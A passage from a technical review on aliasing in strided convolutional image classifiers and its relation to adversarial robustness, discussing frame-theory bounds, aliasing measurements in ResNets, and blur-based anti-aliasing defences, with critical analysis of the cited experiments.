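The example also shows why the product of the layers' gains, which Grishina and colleagues note is an upper bound on the network's gain, can be far above the true value when the layers amplify different inputs. In *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022) derived an exact formula for the singular values of strided layers on images and used it to cap them during training. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.2% without a cap, 53.3% with a cap of 1, and 55.8% with a cap of 2. They point out that even when every convolution is capped, skip connections, batch normalization and other parts of the network leave its overall gain unbounded. Capping had a larger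 effect in a VGG network, which has no skip connections.

### Recovering waves from several channels

Each output channel gives a weighted sum of the wave amplitudes in each alias group, which is one equation in those amplitudes. At stride 2 on a row, each group has two unknown amplitudes, so a later layer can recover both waves from two channels whose equations are independent. The earlier sum and difference channels are such a pair, so together they lose no information.

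On an image with $C$ input channels, each group has $CS^2$ unknowns. Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that a layer with at least that many output channels can preserve the length of every input exactly, if the stride is no larger than the kernel. The first convolution of an ImageNet ResNet has 3 input channels and stride 2, so it needs 12 output channels, and it has 64. Later halvings of the resolution double the number of channels but keep only a quarter of the positions, so the output has half as many numbers as the input and cannot preserve the length of every input. The 1×1 skip connection loses even more, because its kernel never covers some of the pixels and extra channels cannot recover them.

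Having enough equations is not sufficient if they are nearly redundant, since solving them would then magnify small errors. Haider and colleagues analyse this with frame theory, the study of sets of measurements that determine a signal stably. Consider a row $x$ of $D$ numbers and a layer with $J$ filters $m_1,\dots,m_J$, whose outputs are $z_1,\dots,z_J$. The layer is a frame if there are positive numbers $A$ and $B$ such that

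$$A\|x\|^2\le\sum_{j=1}^J\|z_j\|^2\le B\|x\|^2$$

for every input. With the best possible constants, $\sqrt B$ is the largest gain and $\sqrt A$ the smallest. A positive $A$ means that the outputs determine the input. If $A=B$, the frame is tight, and the layer amplifies all directions equally.

Haider and colleagues estimate these constants from the layer's aliasing terms,

$$G_n[k]=\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^J\hat m_j[k]\,\overline{\hat m_j[k-nM]},\qquad n=0,\dots,S-1.$$

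The term $G_0[k]$ is the total response of all the filters to wave $k$. The other terms compare the responses to wave $k$ with the responses to its aliases, and here contributions from different channels can cancel. The estimates are

$$A=\min_k\Big(G_0[k]-\sum_{n\ge1}|G_n[k]|\Big),\qquad B=\max_k\Big(G_0[k]+\sum_{n\ge1}|G_n[k]|\Big),$$

where the estimate of $A$ is valid only if it is positive. They follow from a standard fact about matrices. In the Fourier domain, the squared gain comes from a matrix with $G_0$ on its diagonal and the other aliasing terms off it, and the eigenvalues can differ from the diagonal entries by at most the sum of the other entries in a row. The frame is tight exactly when $G_0$ is the same at every frequency and all the other terms are zero.

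For the filter $[1,1]/2$ alone, on eight samples with stride 2, the estimate of $B$ is 0.604. The true value is 0.5, the square of the 0.707 gain found above. The estimate of $A$ is negative, so it gives no guarantee. It could not be positive, because four outputs cannot determine eight inputs. Adding a second channel with the filter $[1,-1]/2$ makes $G_0$ equal to 1/2 everywhere and cancels $G_1$, so $A=B=1/2$. The largest gain is still 0.707, but every input now has that gain.

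These estimates require a separate calculation for each signal length. A second version of the theorem requires only one calculation, on a row about twice as long as the kernel, and its bounds hold for all longer rows. However, these bounds are looser. For $[1,1]/2$ alone, $B$ becomes 0.75.

Haider and colleagues also study layers before training, when the weights are random with mean zero. If the kernel length is a multiple of the stride, the aliasing terms other than $G_0$ are zero on average. With the weights scaled so that $G_0$ averages 1, each term has a variance between $1/J$ and $2/J$, or between 0.004 and 0.008 for $J = 256$ filters. A wide layer with one input channel therefore starts out close to tight, even though each output channel aliases.

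That conclusion is harder to extend to the layers inside an image classifier, because the theory is for one-dimensional kernels, such as those in audio networks. It handles several input channels by interleaving them into one long row, which multiplies the stride by the number of channels. With 64 input channels and stride 2, there are 127 aliasing terms besides $G_0$. For 256 random filters, each term has a standard deviation of at least 1/16, so the sum of their absolute values will usually exceed $G_0$ and make the estimate of $A$ useless. The exact formula of Senderovich and colleagues is a better tool for images. Haider and colleagues used their aliasing terms to make random linear layers tight, with an objective that was up to 32 times faster to compute than the usual one. They trained no classifiers this way, so the effect on robustness is untested.

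### What a linear analysis leaves out

The exact results assume that images wrap around, but most networks pad with zeros. The upper limit on the gain still holds with zero padding. Grishina and colleagues cite a result that a zero-padded layer with stride 1 never amplifies an input by more than the layer's largest response over all frequencies. But the most amplified input is no longer exactly a wave. This difference should matter most in late layers, since 24 of the 49 positions in a 7×7 map lie on its border.

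Nonlinearities are a bigger omission. Near a given image, a network with ReLUs acts as a linear map on small enough perturbations, but that map is not a stack of convolutions, because each ReLU passes the perturbation at some positions and blocks it at others. This masking depends on the image and mixes waves from different alias groups. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail in deep networks, and their propositions do not cover max pooling. They still expected single waves to disturb the hidden layers strongly, and they tested this with attacks.

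A large change in a feature map also need not change the label. ResNets average each final feature map to one number before computing the scores. In a linear network with stride 1, that average depends only on the mean of each colour channel, so adding a wave could change the feature maps a lot without affecting the scores. With the strides of an ImageNet ResNet, the scores would also depend on the 1,023 other waves that fold onto uniform grey. These are the waves whose numbers of cycles down and across the image are both multiples of 7. In this linear model, a wave can change the label only through aliasing. In a real network, however, a ReLU also turns part of a wave into a constant, which reaches the scores without aliasing.

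## How much aliasing trained networks contain, and whether it tracks vulnerability

Two research groups have measured aliasing in trained classifiers. Both found a lot of it, but they disagree about whether it is closely related to adversarial attacks.

### Folded frequencies in a ResNet-34

In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön found that ResNets can tell waves apart despite aliasing, apparently because their channels compensate for one another. Each test pattern was a vertical cosine multiplied by a horizontal one, plus noise. The phases were random, so the network could not rely on where the crests fell. Other researchers had earlier found that convolutional networks failed at a similar task with one-dimensional signals. Ribeiro and Schön suspect that those networks had too few filters.

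They also note that the sampling theorem gives a sufficient condition for recovering a signal, and that a signal made of only a few waves may be recoverable from fewer samples. Their test patterns are close to the easiest case of this kind. Photographs contain many waves at once, so success on the test is weak evidence about photographs.

For photographs, Ribeiro and Schön examined a ResNet-34 with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They looked at every step where it downsamples, including those on the skip connections. At each step they computed the map just before the network discards samples and took its Fourier transform. A wave counts as significant if its coefficient exceeds a tenth of the largest coefficient in the downsampled map. Each output frequency then gets one of four labels, depending on which of the four waves in its alias group are significant:

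- *No pass*: none of them.
- *Non-aliased*: only the wave that belongs at that frequency.
- *Aliased*: a single wave that belongs elsewhere.
- *Aliased-tangled*: two or more waves, whose sum is harder to undo.

About half of the output frequencies were aliased, and most of those were tangled. The share was higher in the deeper layers, while the early layers had more frequencies with no significant wave. So training on ImageNet did not turn the strided kernels into good anti-aliasing filters, although it could have.

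The figure of one half depends on a low threshold. In the paper's version of the folding formula, the output is the average of the four coefficients, so a wave counts as significant when it contributes a fortieth of the largest output. The printed rule also treats the first term of the folding sum as the wave that belongs, which is wrong for output indices above half the grid. Applied literally, the rule would label at least half of the significant frequencies in a perfectly smoothed map as aliased. This error does not affect the tangled label, which only requires several significant waves, so the finding that tangling is common stands.

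Ribeiro and Schön found that the share of aliased frequencies was almost the same for photographs the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. Under a 100-step PGD attack the share rose only slightly, and they concluded that aliasing did not seem to be the main weakness that attacks exploit.

The result for attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a frequency that is already tangled stays tangled however much an attacker adds to it. A perturbation could therefore do its harm through folding while hardly changing the number of tangled frequencies. The result is still evidence against the idea that attacks work by creating aliasing where there was little before.

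### A measure of folded amplitude

Grabinski's dissertation *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (2025), which includes work first published in 2022, measures how much amplitude folds instead of counting frequencies. The calculation has four steps for a strided convolution with an $N \times N$-pixel output.

1. Apply the convolution with stride 2, take the Fourier transform of the result and divide by $N^2$. Call this spectrum $G^{\text{stride}}$.
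2. Apply the same kernel with stride 1, which gives a map of $2N\times 2N$ pixels. Take its transform and divide by $4N^2$.
3. Set every coefficient at or above the new Nyquist limit to zero, and join the four remaining corners into an $N\times N$ spectrum, $G^{\text{low}}$. This is the spectrum that the layer would produce with an ideal low-pass filter before the stride.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two spectra, and average over the $K$ channels:

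$$AM=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{k,l}\Big|G^{\text{stride}}_c[k,l]-G^{\text{low}}_c[k,l]\Big|.$$

With these scalings, each coefficient of $G^{\text{stride}}$ is the sum of the four waves in an alias group, and the matching coefficient of $G^{\text{low}}$ is the one wave in the group that does not fold. Their difference is the sum of the three waves that do. The measure is zero if nothing folds, and an alternating pattern of amplitude 0.1 that reaches the stride unfiltered adds 0.1 to it.

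Grabinski applied the measure to CIFAR-10 networks with two architectures, WRN-28-10 and PreAct ResNet-18. The first is a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels, and the second is an 18-layer ResNet that puts batch normalization and ReLU before each convolution. The adversarially trained networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models.

Among the WRN-28-10 networks, those with less aliasing had higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The correlation between aliasing and this accuracy was −0.87 on the main path and −0.97 on the skip connection at the first halving of the resolution, and −0.77 and −0.91 at the second. The PreAct ResNet-18 networks showed a similar pattern at their first two halvings. At the third, where the feature map shrinks to 4×4, robust and standard networks aliased about equally. Grabinski suggests that deep layers hold sparse, abstract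 information that aliasing is less likely to damage, but does not test this.

### Aliasing during adversarial training

The dissertation also measures aliasing at each epoch (one pass through the training data), using 100 random training images. In adversarially trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks, aliasing at the first two halvings stayed below that of a standard network throughout training.

Networks trained against FGSM are prone to catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD dropped to zero between epochs 60 and 70 in a WRN-28-10 and around epoch 180 in a PreAct ResNet-18. In both networks, aliasing jumped at the same time and then stayed high. Accuracy on clean images was not a consistent warning sign, since it fell in the WRN-28-10 and rose in the PreAct ResNet-18.

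Grabinski turned this into a stopping rule. After each epoch, the rule averages the aliasing on the main path and the skip connection where the network first halves its resolution. If the average is more than 33% above the median of earlier epochs, training stops and the rule returns the previous weights. The rule needs no attack and takes about 0.9 seconds per epoch, compared with 1.3 seconds for a check with PGD.

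The table gives her results for PreAct ResNet-18 networks, with aliasing measured at the first halving. "Free" training reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by using each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. The last row shows results for a training scheme by Rice and colleagues.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
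| Standard | 93.29% | 0.00% | 12.12 |
| FGSM, no early stopping | 90.85% | 7.05% | 9.31 |
| FGSM, stopped by a PGD check | 80.16% | 39.76% | 6.14 |
| FGSM, stopped by the aliasing rule | 82.91% | 52.43% | 5.78 |
| Free | 83.86% | 48.10% | 5.62 |
| PGD | 85.06% | 56.37% | 6.30 |
| Rice and colleagues | 84.58% | 46.70% | 3.99 |

The aliasing rule beat the PGD check by almost 13 points. It's hard to credit this to a better signal, because in five test runs, a 30% to 35% rise in aliasing gave the same stopping epoch as PGD. The gap may come from differences between runs or from the exact criterion in the PGD check. Grabinski chose the 33% threshold by looking at those five runs, so they do not test it independently. She also notes that any early stopping has the drawback of leaving a network that has not finished learning.

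### How far the correlation goes

Grabinski takes these results as strong evidence that aliasing and robustness are closely related, and hypothesizes that aliasing is one of the main causes of vulnerability. The correlations give this hypothesis limited support because they include very few standard networks. The WRN-28-10 comparison has two, both with zero accuracy under attack, and the PreAct ResNet-18 comparison has one. When one cluster of networks has zero robustness and another has far more, almost any property that differs between the clusters will correlate strongly with robustness. The two standard WRN-28-10 networks also differ in aliasing, apparently because of their training recipes, yet neither has any robustness.

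Across all seven networks in the table, the correlation between aliasing and accuracy under PGD is −0.90. Without the standard network and the FGSM network that collapsed, it is +0.19. Of the remaining five, all adversarially trained, the most robust network has the most aliasing, and the one with the least aliasing is the second least robust. These five show no sign that more robust networks alias less, which one might expect if aliasing drove vulnerability, but five networks are too few to rule out a relationship.

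The training curves are better evidence, since each follows a single network with a fixed architecture, dataset and attack. However, the two changes happen at about the same epoch, so the curves do not show which came first. Catastrophic overfitting also makes a network resemble a standard one in other ways. For example, the network's confidence in its wrong answers to attacked images had been low but rose sharply at the same time. Overconfidence is more plausibly a symptom of the collapse than its cause, and the same could be true of aliasing. Removing aliasing is a more direct test, and Grabinski and colleagues found that pooling in the Fourier domain prevented the collapse in their FGSM-trained networks.

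### What the measure responds to

The measure adds up absolute amplitudes, so it depends on the size of the feature map. If a map's values resemble random noise, doubling its width doubles the measure. Grabinski says this size dependence is why aliasing looks higher at the first halving of a WRN-28-10 than at the second. It probably also helps explain why Ribeiro and Schön, who counted shares, found more aliasing in deep layers while Grabinski found less. It cannot explain her correlations, because each correlation compares maps of the same size.

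A more serious problem is that the measure depends on the scale of the values in the map. In both architectures, batch normalization follows the strided convolution on the main path. Doubling all the weights of that convolution would double the measure, but batch normalization would cancel the change and the network's predictions would stay the same. Part of the difference between robust and standard networks could therefore reflect the size of these weights. Dividing the folded amplitude by the map's total amplitude would remove this ambiguity. The skip connections, where the correlations are strongest, are less affected because the network adds their output to another map before normalizing the sum.

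Aliasing also varies a lot from image to image. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) reports that the measure averages 0.17 for plain striding on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation just as large. If feature maps vary to a similar degree, an average over 100 images has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. A jump of a third would still be clear, but small differences between networks would be unreliable.

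Even with a perfect scale, two mismatches would remain. The measure treats each channel separately, unlike the frame theory of Haider and colleagues, so a high value need not mean that the layer as a whole has lost information. It also covers only strided convolutions, which excludes the aliasing that nonlinearities create. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba count nonlinearities as a separate source.

In one experiment in the dissertation, Grabinski trained small networks on MNIST handwritten digits with different types of downsampling, using three random starting points for each type. Grabinski then attacked the networks with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

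| Downsampling | Aliasing, standard training | Aliasing, FGSM training | Accuracy under attack, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 8.91 ± 2.17 | 9.15 ± 5.42 | 54.97% ± 38.98 |
| Max pooling | 29.07 ± 2.10 | 11.49 ± 0.98 | 25.05% ± 10.21 |
| Average pooling | 18.50 ± 0.95 | 16.75 ± 2.11 | 55.86% ± 35.55 |

After standard training, aliasing differed threefold between the downsampling types, but all the networks had zero accuracy under attack, so the perturbation budget was too large to reveal any effect. After FGSM training, average pooling had the most aliasing and also the highest average robustness, just ahead of strided convolution. In an earlier version of the experiment, with one run per network, average pooling had the least aliasing of the three, at 4.36, but that version's ordering did not hold when the experiment was repeated. The robustness figures vary too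 much between runs to establish a ranking, probably because some of the networks collapsed.

Grabinski also trained a fully connected network on MNIST, which has no stride or sampling grid and so none of the aliasing that her measure detects. It had about as many weights as the convolutional network, and both had zero accuracy at a budget of 0.3. Below about 0.07, the convolutional network was more robust. Adversarial vulnerability therefore doesn't require aliasing from downsampling, although such aliasing may still add to it.

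### A common cause: less reliance on high frequencies

Adversarial training might reduce aliasing and vulnerability without one reduction causing the other. The filter's response to a wave above the new Nyquist limit determines how much amplitude folds. If the stride were 1, the same response would determine how much of the wave reached the next layer. So a network whose filters respond weakly to fine waves will alias less, and it will be less sensitive to fine perturbations with or without downsampling.

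There is good evidence that adversarial training shifts networks towards low frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), adversarially trained networks were more robust to high-frequency noise than the standard network, which coped better with noise confined to the lowest frequencies. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) reports a similar effect on high-frequency noise, and an additional gain from pushing adversarially trained networks further towards low frequencies. The adversarially trained network in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) relied mostly on the low frequencies of both clean and attacked images and made little use of the rest.

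*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), a wider comparison of ImageNet models, found that a stronger low-frequency bias was associated with adversarial robustness but had no meaningful correlation with most other kinds of generalization. Robustness also eventually fell when the bias became too strong.

Changing the filters directly is a stronger test. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer kernels, with neighbouring weights more alike. Smoothing the first-layer kernels of a standard network, without retraining, raised its accuracy under PGD from 0.3% to 8.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack, so smoothing reproduced only a small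 part of the benefit. Even that part may be overstated, because accuracy barely dropped when the budget tripled, which can be a sign that PGD is failing to find perturbations that exist.

The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because smoother kernels in the first layer also leave less high-frequency content for later strides to fold. The ConvMixer gives a cleaner comparison because it downsamples only once, at its input. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports that smoothing the random, untrained spatial filters of a ConvMixer made it significantly more robust without reducing clean accuracy. No stride follows those filters, so the gain cannot come from less folding.

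Smoothness does not fully explain robustness either. Ordinary training already gives a ConvMixer filters that concentrate on low frequencies, but networks with those filters were less robust than networks with random filters.

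## Blurring before downsampling

The most direct way to reduce aliasing is to apply a fixed blur before each step that discards samples. Researchers first did this to make networks more accurate and more stable under shifts, and later tested it against attacks.

### BlurPool

Zhang combined a fixed blur and a stride into one layer, BlurPool, which replaces average pooling and follows the sliding maximum in max pooling. A strided convolution instead runs with stride 1, followed by ReLU and then BlurPool, which smooths the map and discards samples. The blur is [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] or [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] along each axis, scaled so that its weights sum to 1. Running a convolution with stride 1 takes about four times as much computation as with stride 2, so Zhang left the first and most computationally intensive strided convolution in each ResNet unchanged.

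The longest blur raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.2% to 77.0%. It also raised consistency, which is how often the network gives two different shifts of a photograph the same label, from 89.2% to 91.3%. A ResNet-101, with twice as many layers and no blur, was more accurate at 77.4% but reached only 89.8% consistency. Zhang was surprised that blurring improved accuracy, because it removes information.

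Zhang also let the blur's weights change during training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight filter. Ordinary training does little to preserve a good blur, which fits Ribeiro and Schön's finding that a trained ResNet-34 still aliased heavily. A fixed blur also made the learned kernels in Zhang's networks smoother, so a difference between a blurred network and an ordinary one may come from layers far from any strided layer.

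These short filters leave a lot of aliasing. In *UNet-AF*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026) studied networks that sharpen blurred photographs. They measured how closely the output moves with the input when the input shifts by a fraction of a pixel. They removed the other sources of aliasing and varied the pooling. Max pooling scored 46.3 decibels, Zhang's blurred max pooling 47.0, and an exact low-pass filter 81.6, an error about 50 times smaller than with Zhang's version. Average pooling scored 46.6, so taking the maximum is not the only cause of the error. Azulay and Weiss found that in classifiers, too, the blur only partly removes the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts.

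### Blurs that adapt to the image

Using the same blur everywhere may be too weak for fine texture and too strong for edges. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) therefore had the network predict a separate blur for every position in the map. To save computation, they divided the channels into eight groups and used one blur per group at each position. A small convolutional layer outputs the blur weights, and a softmax makes them positive and sum to 1. In the trained networks, the predicted blurs were strongest where the map had fine detail.

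On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 reached 77.7% accuracy without a blur, 78.4% with a fixed 3×3 blur and 79.0% with the adaptive blur. Consistency was 90.6%, 91.6% and 91.8%, respectively, so the adaptive blur improved on the fixed one mostly in accuracy. With 5×5 filters, the fixed blur no longer improved accuracy, while the adaptive blur kept most of its gain.

Positive weights that sum to 1 don't guarantee a low-pass filter. If nearly all the weight falls on the central position, the map passes through almost unchanged, and if it falls equally on two positions two pixels apart, the alternating pattern passes at nearly full strength. A blur that varies from place to place also creates new frequencies, because it multiplies the map by varying weights. The extra trainable layers could also raise accuracy without reducing aliasing.

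*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) instead varies the blur with depth, because high frequencies made up a larger share of the deeper feature maps. As its title indicates, it also changes the activation function.

### Where a blur helps

Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, asked which parts of a network need a blur. A kernel can learn to prevent aliasing only if it is wide enough and lies between the last operation that could have introduced high frequencies, such as a ReLU, and the stride. A ResNet's first 7×7 convolution easily meets both conditions, but the 1×1 kernel on a strided skip connection can't smooth anything.

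They added fixed blurs to different parts of a ResNet-50, which had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.49% without them. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, for a [1, 2, 1] blur placed between the convolution or pooling operation and its stride.

| Location of the blur | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strided skip connections | 77.15% |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.88% |
| Max pooling | 76.56% |
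| First convolution | 76.10% |
| All convolutional layers | 73.91% |

Blurring everything with longer filters, both before and after each convolution, lowered accuracy to about 61%. The best design blurred every strided step except the first convolution and reached 77.47%. EfficientNet-B0, whose strided layers all have kernels at least three pixels wide, gained only about 0.25 points. These results fit the idea that a blur helps most where the network cannot learn one.

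The gain on skip connections may come from recovered information as well as reduced aliasing, because a blur lets the positions that a strided 1×1 kernel skips contribute to the output. For wider kernels, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a related explanation by moving the blur and stride ahead of the convolution, so that each output drew on a larger area. The gain was smaller, so a larger area alone did not explain it. With a 1×1 kernel, this move doesn't change the output, so the test can't show whether recovered information contributes to the gain on skip connections.

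They also criticize Zhang for placing the blur after the ReLU, where it smooths the nonlinearity's output as well as preventing aliasing. Their own design applies the ReLU after the stride, on the smaller map. They consider the high frequencies the ReLU creates harmless until the next stride, but some are too high for the smaller grid and alias immediately. In Zhang's order, the ReLU acts on a grid twice as fine, which probably reduces aliasing both at the ReLU and at the next stride but requires more computation.

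### Results on corrupted photographs

ImageNet-C is a test set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Zhang's longest blur lowered a ResNet-50's average error on it from 60.6% to 58.1%. The error fell by 4.4 points on the three kinds of random noise and by 1.4 to 2.7 points on average for blurred images, weather effects and digital distortions such as JPEG compression. It rose very slightly for motion blur and elastic distortion.

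Vasconcelos and colleagues report corruption error, which is a network's error as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Their blurred ResNet-50 scored 70.0, compared with 76.7 for a published ResNet-50 and 73.4 for Zhang's version. Most of the improvement over the published network comes from something other than the blur, because their own ResNet-50 without blur scored 71.2. That network trained for 180 epochs, twice as long as the blurred one, which may have given it an advantage. They also compared networks that each trained for 180 epochs with data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. The table averages their results by type of corruption.

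| Type of corruption | No blur | Blur | Augmentation, no blur | Augmentation and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71.3 | 69.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Blur | 78.3 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 76.3 |
| Weather | 61.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 | 55.8 |
| Digital | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| All 15 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

Without augmentation, the frost corruption alone accounted for nearly half of the improvement. With augmentation, the blur made no difference on noise, the corruption with the most high-frequency content, and the largest gains were on glass blur, zoom blur and pixelation. This is hard to explain if the blur only stops fine noise from folding. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that aliasing can corrupt the whole spectrum, and that a network without aliasing learns better features at every frequency. As evidence, they report that the network with the blur beat the ordinary one whichever of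 16 frequency bands they removed from the test images.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Theory does predict that a blur should help with random noise. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, consider an image of $H\times W$ pixels with independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ at each pixel. A layer $D_s$ applies a low-pass filter and then keeps every $s$-th pixel along each axis. Under a condition on how quickly the filter's response falls with frequency, the noise energy per output pixel satisfies

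$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\|D_s\eta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2HW/s^2}\le\frac{C}{s^2}$$

for a constant $C$. The reason is that independent noise has the same average energy at every frequency, and the filter passes only about one frequency in $s^2$. Without a filter, each surviving pixel keeps all its noise and the ratio is 1. At stride 2, Zhang's three blurs reduce it to 0.25, 0.14 and 0.075.

Kim and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on five small image collections with added Gaussian noise. They replaced the max pooling near the input with average pooling or plain subsampling. Average pooling was the most accurate on all five. On aircraft photographs, it reached 43.1%, compared with 27.3% for max pooling and 24.7% for subsampling. Averaging on the skip connections also helped. ResNet-D, which does this, beat ResNet-C, which uses the usual strided 1×1 convolution there, by 1.3 to 12.7 points.

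Averaging a 2×2 window halves the standard deviation of independent noise because the errors partly cancel, but if an attacker adds ε to all four pixels, the average moves by the full ε. Any blur with positive weights that sum to 1 also passes such a uniform shift unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the largest change an attacker can make to a single output under an ℓ∞ budget. Kim and colleagues prove one worst-case result, which is for an ℓ2 budget. They show that a change to a 2×2 window moves its average by at most half the ℓ2 norm of the change, but can move its maximum by the full norm. The result covers a single pooling window, and their experiments used only random noise.

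The classifier studies by Zhang, Zou and Vasconcelos have the same gap. The only adversary Zhang tested shifts the image, and he left adversarial changes to pixel values for future work.

### Anti-aliasing as a defence

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba filled this gap in 2022, after presenting their example of the strided gradient filter. They wanted a defence that follows from sampling theory and adds no trained parts, so they changed every kind of layer that can alias.

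Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba run each strided layer at stride 1, smooth its output with a Kaiser filter, and then discard samples. This filter is an ideal low-pass filter shortened to a few weights, which taper towards the ends to limit the ripples that shortening causes. At stride 2, the new Nyquist limit is a quarter of a cycle per pixel, and they set the filter's cutoff at half of that. The filter therefore weakens some waves that the smaller grid could represent, which they accept as a compromise between removing aliases and preserving the image. The filter has seven weights along each axis for a map 32 pixels high, five for 16 pixels, and three for 8 pixels or fewer.

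At each ReLU, the network interpolates the feature map onto a grid twice as fine, applies the ReLU, then filters and downsamples the result. The degree-4 approximation of ReLU requires a fourfold margin in frequency. The finer grid provides a factor of two, and a blur provides the rest. A grid four times as fine would remove the need for the blur but use far more memory. Max pooling also runs on the doubled grid.

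Because they did not expect blurring alone to be enough against an attacker, they also changed the ReLU itself. If $Z_q$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of a channel's entries lie, the quantile-shifted ReLU is

$$\mathrm{QReLU}_q(Z)=\max\big(Z+\max(-Z_q,0),\,0\big).$$

They chose $q=0.4$, so if fewer than 60% of the entries in a channel are positive, the function raises the whole channel until 60% are. They reason that an ordinary ReLU acts like irregular sampling because it keeps positive entries and discards negative ones, so keeping more entries limits how much it can distort the signal. The shift is only a quarter of a standard deviation for a channel with normally distributed entries and mean zero, but the change is drastic for a channel that is positive at just a few positions, such as a detector for a rare feature.

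The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. "Input blur" means a single [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] blur applied to the image, with the rest of the network unchanged. The combined defence in the last row changes only the first two of the network's five blocks of layers.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| Input blur | 90.80% | 29.66% | 3.97% | 0.03% |
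| Anti-aliasing | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% |
| Adversarial training | 83.58% | 74.66% | 63.85% | 42.08% |
| Both | 82.95% | 74.20% | 62.63% | 39.50% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, anti-aliasing raised accuracy under attack by 50 points without training the network on attacked images. Most of that gain was gone at 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10. Anti-aliasing also lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. It typically added only 10% to 30% to training time, whereas adversarial training usually made training three to four times as long.

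Clean accuracy fell much more on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64×64 images, dropping from 66.61% to 48.53%, while accuracy at 2/255 rose from 4.04% to 21.83%. Adversarial training did better on both, with 55.57% on clean images and 45.41% at 2/255. Anti-aliasing alone had only two advantages over adversarial training on this dataset. It took less compute, and it kept more accuracy under the single-step attack at the largest ℓ2 budget.

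The combination of anti-aliasing and adversarial training did best against ℓ2 attacks. At the largest ℓ2 budget, adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 22.28% to 38.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.29% to 47.10% on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points on each dataset. The adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 results measure robustness to a kind of attack not used in training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not compare the combination with a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, which would be a more demanding test.

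### Is 20-step PGD strong enough?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba ran PGD for 20 steps, with the other settings at their attack library's defaults, and did not run AutoAttack. They argue that PGD is a strong test here because every change they made is differentiable and works the same way in training and testing. They add that the network could not have trained if the gradients were misleading. But successful training doesn't show that PGD is a strong test, because a network can train well and still end up with gradients that round to zero, which defeat PGD.

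An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better one might succeed where it failed. A stronger attack therefore couldn't raise the weak 5.65% result at 8/255, but AutoAttack might lower the 61.67% at 2/255. PGD nearly always succeeds at 8/255, which gives some reassurance about the 2/255 result, because an attack without a useful gradient would probably fail at both budgets.

The ℓ2 results on TinyImageNet are more doubtful. When the ℓ2 budget quadrupled, the combined defence's accuracy fell only from 54.98% to 47.10% under PGD, and from 56.30% to 54.43% under the single-step attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that both attacks "appear completely beaten", but such small drops may only mean that the attacks are failing to find adversarial examples that exist, so this result in particular needs a stronger test.

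### How much of the gain comes from downsampling?

None of their networks changes only the downsampling. They tested the filters without the quantile shift, but that version still includes the finer grid around every ReLU. This version did about as well as the full defence in a VGG-11 at small budgets, but significantly worse in the ResNet-50, so the 50-point gain depends partly on a shift in the ReLU that is unrelated to the stride.

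Part of the gain presumably comes from the input blur weakening fine perturbations before they reach the network. The blur changes no layer, yet it accounts for 18 of the 50 points on CIFAR-10. But it also leaves less fine detail for later strides to alias, so the cause of these 18 points is ambiguous. On TinyImageNet, the same blur gained almost nothing while the full defence gained 18 points, so filtering inside the network can help where filtering the image does not.

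Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also varied how many of the five blocks they changed. Changing the first two or three was usually enough for nearly all of the robustness. This fits Grabinski's finding that aliasing differs most between robust and standard networks at the first downsampling steps. The result would also make sense if the filters worked by removing fine detail in general, because the early feature maps hold the most of it.

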